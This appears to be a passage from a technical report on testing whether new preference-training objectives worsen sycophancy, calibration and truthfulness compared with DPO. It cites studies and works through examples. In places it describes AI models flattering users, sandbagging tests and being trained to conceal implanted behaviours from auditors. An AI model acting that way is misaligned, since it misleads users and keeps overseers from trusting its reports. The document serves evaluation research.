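The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters favour answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when such a bias makes the trained model more sycophantic.

They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let *p* be the starting model's chance of agreeing. If RLHF reaches its exact optimum, that chance changes by

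$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\right]\right)$$

where *r* is the reward, and β and *Z* are the penalty weight and rescaling factor from DPO's derivation. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight.) Agreement rises if the bracket is positive.

For example, suppose the starting model agrees 10% of the time and every agreeing answer gets a reward 1 higher than every correction. Training raises the chance of agreement to 23% with β = 1 and to 45% with β = 0.5. If the starting model is confident enough in the facts to agree only 0.1% of the time, training with β = 0.5 raises that to only 0.7%. The theory predicts the largest increases in agreement where the model was already uncertain.

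With a strong penalty (a large β), sycophancy rises if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections. With a weak penalty, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have the higher average.

The rewards depend on the raters' choices. If these choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, agreeing answers get higher rewards on average exactly when the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correction is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get lower rewards on average. For example, if they have a 60% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten but only a 1% chance in the tenth, the log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.60 in the other. The average is about −0.09, so training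 with a strong penalty would reduce sycophancy.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. Average sycophancy could therefore stay the same even when it rises on some prompts.

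The theory assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. DPO's derivation starts from the same optimum, but DPO training uses only a fixed set of preference pairs, so the theory can't predict which of two losses will produce more sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues checked whether rater bias could explain their results, using Claude Sonnet 5 to score agreement in the OLMo preference data. Preferred answers agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. On prompts like these, the theory predicts less sycophancy. Sycophancy instead rose on a kind of prompt that the data hardly contain, so a trained model can be sycophantic even when a check of the preference labels finds no bias.

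### Facts, flattery and conduct

A model can hold firm on facts and still flatter the user or excuse bad behaviour, so a gate needs separate tests for these.

*Agreement on facts* has the most benchmarks. SycophancyEval includes questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and others in which the user asks whether the model is sure. SycEval uses mathematical and medical questions. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which has 500 conversations of five turns each. Some build on a false premise, some build on a stereotype, and others require the model to defend an assigned side of a debate. The benchmark records how many turns the model holds out and, in the debates, how often it changes sides. Qwen2.5-7B held out for an average of 0.83 turns in the debates, and the 72-billion-parameter version held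 out for 4.90. The debates have no correct side, so they measure firmness more than honesty. *SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns, in which each new challenge responds to the model's last reply.

*Flattery*, or praise that the user hasn't earned, was one of the faults that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update. A test that checks only the final answer will miss it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often surround a correction with affirming phrases, which a single label for the whole reply can't capture. One rule in *FIGS*, a newer benchmark (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), is that praise and blame must match the evidence. A model would break this rule by telling a manager that a complaint about a late colleague proves exceptional leadership. FIGS has 500 scenarios, and a simulated user adapts to the model's replies over ten turns.

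*Validation of conduct* means endorsing what the user did or plans to do. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, which uses requests for personal advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, eight models still took the poster's side 42% of the time on average. The current version also includes 1,591 conflicts, each told once by each party. If a model tells both parties they were not in the wrong, it is siding with whoever is talking, and evaluators can detect this without deciding who was right.

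ELEPHANT also counts emotional validation as sycophancy. Models offered it in 76% of replies to advice questions, and people in 22%. Pulipaka and colleagues object that this penalises ordinary kindness, so FIGS scores empathy separately from yielding. When they told models to put accuracy first, the models tended to become cold and dismissive. This is the same kind of fault as over-refusal, and a gate that measures only yielding would reward it.

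A good score on one kind of sycophancy is weak evidence about the others. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of their eight models, whereas SycEval had found it the most sycophantic of the models it tested. In the study by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3's SycEval rate fell from 78.4% to 60.5% between the base model and the supervised checkpoint, but its ELEPHANT score rose from 52.9% to 83.9%.

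### Users who are right

A model that never changes its answers would score perfectly on a test in which every user is wrong. A test could instead use 200 questions, of which each model first answers 100 correctly and 100 incorrectly. Users would then object to the correct answers without giving a reason and offer good evidence against the incorrect ones.

| Model | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
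| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO comparator | 30 | 70 | 140 |
| Candidate A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Candidate B | 10 | 68 | 158 |

Candidate B is the improvement, because it resists empty objections and still responds to evidence. Candidate A gives up right answers least often of the three, but it does not accept corrections and ends with the fewest right answers.

The final column can mislead too. If the models had started with 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the same rates would leave the DPO comparator with 140 right answers, Candidate B with about 176 and Candidate A with all 180. The stubborn model would win because it had so little to correct. Lee gives the general rule. If a model is right at first with probability *a*, drops right answers at rate *k* and corrects wrong ones at rate *c*, its accuracy changes by

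$$(1-a)c - ak$$

The result depends on *a*, which in turn depends on how hard the questions are. A gate should therefore have one threshold for how often the model drops right answers and another for how often it corrects wrong ones.

Preference training can easily produce a model like Candidate A. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) used DPO to teach Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers when users pressed it. On a fact-checking dataset, the model gave way to pressure 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when given a reference note with the evidence. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since on a dataset of questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and made the model slightly better at using evidence.

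Training on both skills together helped, and on the fact-checking dataset it removed the loss. But the two skills still failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. Before any of this training, all four models corrected themselves less often when evidence was presented as the user's claim than when the same evidence was presented as a reference note. A test should therefore include both forms, because otherwise a model that accepts corrections from documents but ignores them from users could pass.

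Opinions need a similar check because they have no right answer. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presents a model with one view and, in a separate conversation, its opposite. Llama-3-8B preferred books to films. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better, but usually disagreed when the user preferred films, so testing only the first view would have made it look sycophantic. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whatever the user said. Buchan then altered the model's internal activations to make it less agreeable. That greatly reduced its agreement on such matters of taste, but also cut its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%.

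### Objectives designed to reduce sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction from their theory. It subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim, where

$$\lambda = \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\right]}$$

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. If agreeing answers always earn 1 more than corrections, λ is exactly 1 and the advantage disappears. The penalty leaves agreement with true claims alone, but training then has to identify which claims are false and which answers agree with them. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model this way, and they warn that a model could learn to exploit mistakes in whatever detects agreement.

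Other methods change the preference pairs. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* describes training with the ordinary DPO loss on pairs in which the preferred answer disagrees with users who are wrong and agrees with users who are right. This balance discourages the model from learning simply to contradict people.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a training method for personal advice. A model lists the other people a conflict affects and simulates their reactions to several draft answers. An answer that everyone accepts counts as better than one that anybody vetoes. The model then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss plus a term that directly raises the better answer's probability. Averaged over four models, endorsement of users who said they intended harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. On Reddit posts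 where the forum blamed the poster, the models took the poster's side 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also measure how often a model blames people who did nothing wrong, the equivalent of an over-refusal test.

*TD-DPO* (2026) modifies DPO to reduce sycophancy in conversations about autism therapy. The modified objective beat SimPO on a sycophancy benchmark for that field with all three models tested. Like the objectives with safety built in, it would still have to pass the rest of the gate, including a test of whether the model accepts valid corrections.

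## Testing truthfulness and calibration

A model that keeps its answers when users object can still state falsehoods with great confidence. Truthfulness tests measure how often it is wrong, and calibration tests measure how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. A gate needs both because preference training can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

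Supervised training pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. If 70% of the training examples complete a sentence one way and 30% another, the loss is lowest when the model gives those completions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that DPO instead fits the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, which does little to determine how probable either answer should be.

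Suppose raters compare answers A and B many times and prefer A 70% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(βρ) = 0.7, which gives

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 8.5 \quad \text{for } \beta = 0.1$$

If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model that started out giving them equal probability would end up making A about 4,800 times as likely as B under DPO with β = 0.1. Most real pairs also appear in the data only once, with a single label, so the data doesn't show the 30% who disagree, and the DPO loss keeps rewarding a wider gap. The hinge and squared losses stop doing so at ρ = 10 when β = 0.1, but that limit is a training setting, not an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

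In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this "preference collapse" and argue that it also affects answers to factual questions. A model trained to separate answers sharply puts nearly all its probability on one option of a multiple-choice question, whether or not that option is correct.

The data matter as well as the loss. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) used ordinary DPO to make a model less overconfident. It describes pairs in which the better answer is a copy of the worse one with its stated confidence lowered for false claims and raised for true ones.

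### Calibration error, worked through

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

*n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *n* is the total. In the example below, a comparator and a candidate each answer 100 questions and get 64 right.

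| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparator | 0.90 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Comparator | 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Candidate | 0.95 | 85 | 56 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Candidate | 0.60 | 15 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The comparator's calibration error is 0.14 and the candidate's is 0.26. The two score the same on accuracy, but someone who double-checks only the low-confidence answers would catch 18 of the comparator's 36 mistakes and only 7 of the candidate's.

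A low calibration error is not enough by itself, because a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.64 would have an error of zero without indicating which answers were wrong. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The constant-confidence model scores 0.5, the comparator 0.58 and the candidate 0.53.

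The two measures can move in opposite directions. Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three ways on the same data, which covered the seven tasks they then tested. These are averages over those tasks:

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
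| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

On school mathematics problems, DPO lowered the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.047, but AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, meaning that confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. According to Xie and colleagues, the calibration error fell because accuracy rose towards a confidence that had been too high. A gate with a threshold for calibration error alone would have counted this change as progress.

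### SimPO, DPO and a capped DPO

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how preference objectives affect factual confidence. It used 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA (facts about people and things, from famous to obscure) and 9,758 from TriviaQA. It measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and judged 493 to be plain falsehoods.

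In five model families, the instruction-tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base model. Mistral-7B's count, for example, rose from 97 to 1,366. Part of the increase comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the tuned models a bare question instead, those models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models.

Those comparisons cover all of post-training. The published checkpoints of Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, show what each stage added. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length do not distort the figures.

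| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

In a well-calibrated model, at most 5% of answers with a confidence of 0.95 or higher are wrong. The base model met that standard, and every later stage moved further from it. Most of the newly confident answers were right, though, so a developer who looked only at those answers would see an improvement.

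For judging a new objective, the more useful experiment is one in which Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs with SimPO, DPO and a modified DPO of their own. Their version replaces βρ in the loss with a capped value:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\min\left(\beta\rho,\; M(x)\right)\right)$$

Once βρ reaches the cap *M*(*x*), the loss is flat and the preference pair no longer changes the model. The cap is lower when the reference model is unsure how to begin its answer, because in those cases it probably doesn't know the facts.

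| Training | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 47.8% | 1,615 | 0.357 |
| SimPO | 45.4% | 1,687 | 0.390 |
| DPO | 47.1% | 1,641 | 0.378 |
| Capped DPO | 47.7% | 1,580 | 0.361 |

SimPO did worst on all three measures, and its calibration error appears to have risen mainly because accuracy fell. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If that holds here, average confidence was about 0.835 before training, 0.844 after SimPO and 0.849 after DPO. Lost accuracy would then account for about three-quarters of SimPO's increase in calibration error, whereas higher confidence would account for about two-thirds of DPO's. Evaluators who see calibration error rise should check whether accuracy fell before attributing the rise to higher confidence.

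The ranking is uncertain. Huang and colleagues report no variation between seeds, and what appears to be the same DPO run has 1,641 confident errors in one table and 1,630 in another. Its calibration error is 0.377 in one place and 0.282 in another, so only figures from the same table are comparable. Changing β can also affect the results more than changing the objective. DPO made 1,701 confident errors at β = 0.05 and 1,595 at β = 0.2, a difference of 106, while SimPO and DPO differ by only 46 in the table above. At β = 0.2, DPO nearly matched the capped version, which made 1,593. These results, from one epoch of training, therefore don't establish that SimPO is worse than DPO, or that the cap beats a well-chosen β.

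Longer training gives clearer evidence for the cap:

| Training | Epoch | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 |
| DPO | 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 |
| DPO | 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 |
| Capped DPO | 1 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 0.279 |
| Capped DPO | 8 | 47.6% | 1,559 | 0.332 |
| Capped DPO | 10 | 47.6% | 1,480 | 0.363 |

The cap preserved accuracy and reduced errors made with confidence above 0.95, but calibration error still rose from 0.279 to 0.363. Since accuracy did not change, the model's average confidence had probably increased. An objective designed to improve one measure of confidence can leave another getting worse. However, few developers would train for ten epochs, as this test did.

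Most of the cap's benefit may come from having one at all, rather than from varying it with the prompt. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, a model trained with DPO made 153 confident errors. A fixed cap cut that to 142, and the best of nine caps that varied with the prompt cut it by only four more, to 138.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

Evaluators can measure a model's confidence by reading its token probabilities, asking it to state a number, or sampling several answers and counting how many agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these measures are not interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

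Token probabilities are easy to collect from an open model, but they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. Huang and colleagues found only 13 confident errors in a Mistral model after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 186 in its base model. The fine-tuned model wrote full sentences, and its average probability fell because words such as "the" and "official" had plausible alternatives. At a lower threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). A candidate objective that makes answers wordier could appear to reduce overconfidence in the same way.

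Users see a model's stated confidence, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that it can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained with RLHF. Small models, however, are poorly suited to testing it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If the candidate and comparator both claim 95% confidence in every answer, their stated confidence can't be used to distinguish them.

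Agreement between samples can be measured without access to the model's probabilities, but it misses mistakes that the model repeats. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*, with a probability of 0.99. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples at a temperature of 0.7 for each of the model's confident errors, it kept giving the same wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, agreement separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.535, compared with 0.661 for token probabilities.

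*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that changing the prompt can change whether stated confidence or token probability appears better calibrated. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four datasets and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed while measuring its token probability after different prompts. The token probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The change of prompt reversed which measure had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

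| Measure | Prompt | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | Best guess and probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability | Bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability | Best guess and probability | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average calibration error of the token probabilities hardly changed, because the probabilities were too low after one prompt and too high after the other. Kim and Kang recommend measuring the probabilities with the prompt that will be used in practice and reporting AUROC alongside calibration error. They tested only short answers given without prior reasoning.

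A screening gate should give every model the same prompt and measure confidence in the way the finished product will use it. For a chat assistant whose users read its hedges and percentages, that is stated confidence. If software passes low-confidence answers to a person, the gate should use the score that the software reads. Anyone reading a paper that proposes a new objective should also check where its confidence scores come from. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports lower calibration error for its DPO variant than for DPO, but takes its confidence scores from a verifier and a judge, so the result is little evidence about the trained model's own confidence.

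Whether a model notices its own mistakes is also worth testing directly. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model asked to check its work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, while two DPO versions flagged 44.7% and 46.3%. The DPO versions were also more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

### Repairing calibration afterwards

Xiao and colleagues tried to restore calibration in four models that had been trained with DPO or RLHF. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, then tested it on similar questions and on a dataset it had not trained on. They compared this with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind the model's probabilities by a single number chosen on labelled questions. This makes the model less confident without changing its answers. The table gives calibration errors.

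| Model | Similar questions: unrepaired | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | New dataset: unrepaired | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

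Fine-tuning cut the error by about two-thirds or more on similar questions and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On the new dataset, temperature scaling did slightly better than fine-tuning for two of the four models. Helpfulness scores barely changed.

Calibration repairs tend to be weaker on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a repair for models that reason before answering. When confidence was averaged over the attempts that gave the most common answer, the repair cut calibration error from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar data and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar data. The repaired models were still slightly worse calibrated on unfamiliar data than the unrepaired models were on familiar data.

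The possibility of repairing a candidate later should not excuse its failure. Xiao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and leave free-form answers to future work. They did not check how the extra training affects refusals or sycophancy. Temperature scaling can't restore lost accuracy, which accounted for most of SimPO's apparent loss of calibration.

If the repair is a fixed part of the training recipe, the fair procedure is to run the whole gate on the repaired candidate and give the DPO comparator the same repair. For example, if fine-tuning lowers the candidate's calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 but the same fine-tuning lowers the comparator's to 0.04, the candidate is still less well calibrated than the comparator.

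### What the truthfulness benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Prompts | What a good model does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite a popular misconception | Avoids repeating it |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions, each with one answer | Answers correctly, or declines if it doesn't know |
| AbstentionBench | 20 datasets, including questions with no known answer, a false premise or too little information | Declines or points out the problem |
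| MASK | Requests that put pressure on the model to contradict its own belief | Says what it believes |

TruthfulQA includes questions such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. It is the most widely reported of the four and the weakest basis for a decision. Its questions have been public since 2021, so models may have trained on them. In the multiple-choice version, the wording of the options often reveals the correct answer. The score also reflects how a model ranks listed answers, which may differ from what it would write. In the free-form version, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so informativeness has a separate score.

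*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma et al., 2024) compares DPO variants on 13 benchmarks, and its results show how misleading relying on TruthfulQA alone can be. The study trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with four preference objectives, including CPO, which drops DPO's reference model and adds a supervised term. TruthfulQA was its only test of truthfulness. The table includes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

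| Training | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 49.5 | 37.7 | 61.0 | 7.47 |
| DPO | 68.2 | 33.6 | 61.6 | 7.51 |
| IPO | 67.0 | 38.1 | 60.7 | 7.60 |
| KTO | 67.0 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 7.51 |
| CPO | 63.9 | 38.5 | 60.5 | 7.08 |

All four objectives beat supervised training on TruthfulQA by at least 14 points. MMLU scores were almost the same for all the models, so they had not learned many new facts. The supervised model trained on UltraChat, while the others trained on UltraFeedback. The original release of UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, so part of the gain may come from practice on the test questions. When Saeidi and colleagues started from a supervised checkpoint instead of the instruction-tuned model, only KTO clearly improved truthfulness.

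Huang and colleagues also trained a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback. Its accuracy on PopQA and TriviaQA fell slightly, and its confident errors increased. World-knowledge scores on SOS-Bench also fell after DPO. A candidate can therefore gain nearly 20 points on TruthfulQA without becoming more reliable about ordinary facts.

In SimpleQA, a grader marks each answer as right, wrong or not attempted, which separates mistakes from admissions of ignorance. OpenAI chose the questions because its own models tended to get them wrong, so a 7-billion-parameter model will know few of the answers, and the test can't show much of a drop in its accuracy. PopQA and TriviaQA suit small models better. For larger models, there is SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from Google researchers.

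AbstentionBench tests models on questions that have no right answer, such as the date of an event that never happened. A model that declined every question would do well on these, so evaluators also need answerable questions, just as a refusal test needs harmless requests.

MASK, from Ren and colleagues, is the only one of the four that tests honesty separately from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes. Preference training can change how consistently a model answers them, and then the candidate and the comparator would be scored on different sets of items. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring only the items on which both models have a consistent belief. They should also count evasive answers separately, since these are neither lies nor truthful answers.

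### Fewer errors through declining more

A model can make fewer errors without having more factual knowledge or being better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly. Suppose the DPO comparator and two candidates are each asked 1,000 factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO comparator | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% |
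| Candidate A | 250 | 250 | 500 | 50% |
| Candidate B | 350 | 250 | 400 | 58% |

Both candidates halve the number of errors. Candidate A declines half the questions at random, so it also loses half its right answers. Candidate B declines more often when it would have been wrong, which shows some ability to predict its own errors.

Some scoring systems subtract points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k*, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 75% for *k* = 3. With that penalty, the comparator would score −1,000, Candidate A −500 and Candidate B −400, so random declining would look like a large improvement. A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat all three.

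Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to remove confident errors with prompts. They asked Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint to review each of its answers and, if it found an error or had any doubt, to correct the answer or say it did not know. This removed 99.5% of the confident errors, but the model kept only 1.9% of its confident right answers. When Qwen3-8B was told to say it did not know unless it was completely confident, it dropped 74.8% of its confident errors and kept 65.2% of the right answers. Both tests changed only the prompt, but preference pairs that favour cautious answers could teach the same habit.

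A gate should therefore limit both how many correct answers a candidate may lose and how many errors it may add, relative to the comparator. If the candidate declines more often, its accuracy on attempted questions helps show whether it is declining the right ones. That accuracy can also rise because the model has learned to attempt only easy questions, so evaluators should also compare the two models on the questions both attempted.

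## Checking that the tests catch real regressions

Any of the tests described so far can miss a regression, so evaluators need to know whether the suite would have caught a fault in a candidate that passes. Choosing well-known benchmarks doesn't establish this. Evaluators can check by running the suite on models known to have a fault and models known to be harmless. The suite is reliable if it flags the faulty models and passes the harmless ones.

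### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a model deliberately trained to have a fault that the suite should detect. One control per fault isn't enough, because a suite that catches a model that never refuses may miss one whose refusal rate has fallen by 5 percentage points. Evaluators therefore train models with each fault at several strengths, for instance by replacing 1%, 5% or 20% of the refusals in the training data with compliant answers. They then measure how strong the fault is in each trained model, using a large set of prompts from outside the suite.

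Some of the experiments in earlier sections can be repeated to produce models with known regressions. Training OLMo-3-7B on 10,000 of the Qwen pairs made it slightly more sycophantic, and training it on 75,000 made it much more so, which gives a weak control and a strong one. Ten epochs of DPO produce an overconfident model, and fewer epochs produce milder overconfidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also provides 56 downloadable versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users and inventing citations.

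A negative control is a harmless retraining. The simplest is DPO rerun with a new seed and tested against the DPO comparator as if it were a new objective. Another is Kruzhilov's rescaled DPO loss, which looks like a new objective in the code but produces much the same model.

The detection rate is the share of positive controls that the suite flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative controls that it flags. A model counts as flagged if it fails any test in the suite. Suppose evaluators get these results:

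| Controls | Models | Flagged | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals down 20 points | 20 | 20 | 100% detected |
| Refusals down 10 points | 20 | 18 | 90% detected |
| Refusals down 5 points | 20 | 9 | 45% detected |
| DPO with new seeds | 40 | 2 | 5% false alarms |

Suppose that 20 of the next 100 candidates have lost 5 points. The suite would flag 9 of them, along with 4 of the 80 harmless ones. Of the 87 that pass, 11 would have lost 5 points. That is 13%, not much better than the 20% before testing. If the 20 had lost 10 points instead, they would make up only about 3% of the candidates that pass. A pass is therefore good evidence that a candidate hasn't lost 10 points, but only weak evidence that it hasn't lost 5.

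The rates are uncertain. With 2 false alarms in 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 17%. Training 100 controls at four GPU-hours each takes more compute than the 84-run comparison described earlier, but evaluators only have to do it once, because they can keep the models and run them through every later version of the suite.

Both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate are necessary, because either one can look excellent alone. *CleanScore* (2026) audits benchmarks by checking whether models do better on the public form of the questions. In simulations, its full decision rule raised a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time. With 200 questions, though, that rule caught a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another, while a looser rule caught it in 96% and 100%.

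Detection can also depend on the form a fault takes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested a method for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately distorts its test results. With the threshold set to flag 10% of 171 genuine models, the method flagged 28 of 31 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 11 of 31 with uniform sandbagging.

### How much evidence exists

There is almost no evidence on how well tests catch regressions caused by preference objectives. No published study appears to train models with varying degrees of loss in refusals, resistance to sycophancy or calibration, run a test suite on them, and report detection and false-alarm rates. The comparisons of objectives in earlier sections show which test scores changed, but not which losses the tests would have missed.

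The closest existing work is on auditing finished models. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested an auditing tool on ordinary models and on copies whose internals had been edited to remove their ability to refuse. The tool's scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 when the questioning and grading models were large enough. This is a sound check, but removing refusals altogether is about the most severe fault possible, so the result gives little evidence about whether the tool could detect a 5-point loss.

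Sheshadri and colleagues found that how a fault is implanted in a model affects how easy it is to find. They implanted each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator using the best tool identified the behaviour in up to 87% of runs on the models trained with documents. The tool helped much less on the models trained with conversations, and among those it barely helped when the concealment training used KTO.

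A new objective causes regressions in yet another way, as a side effect that nobody trained the model to hide. Controls made by preference training are therefore a better guide than downloaded ones, though downloaded ones are still useful as a quick first check.

### Saturated and leaked tests

A test can't reliably show differences between models that score near its top or bottom. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried a well-known role-play jailbreak on 22 models, and 11 refused every request. When they averaged results over three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 could no longer separate the leading models well. Those figures concern leading models, and a benchmark that is useless for them may still suit a 7-billion-parameter model. The practical check is to run the starting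 model and the DPO comparator first and drop any test on which both score near the top or bottom.

Test questions that leak into the training data can bias the comparison even though the candidate and the comparator train on the same pairs. An objective that fits the preferred answers more closely will gain more from the leak, and will look more truthful or safer than it is. Evaluators can search the training data for test prompts, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did with BeaverTails, but a search for matching text misses paraphrases. A few hundred new, unpublished prompts are better protection. If a candidate beats DPO on the public test but not on the new one, the public result probably reflects leakage.

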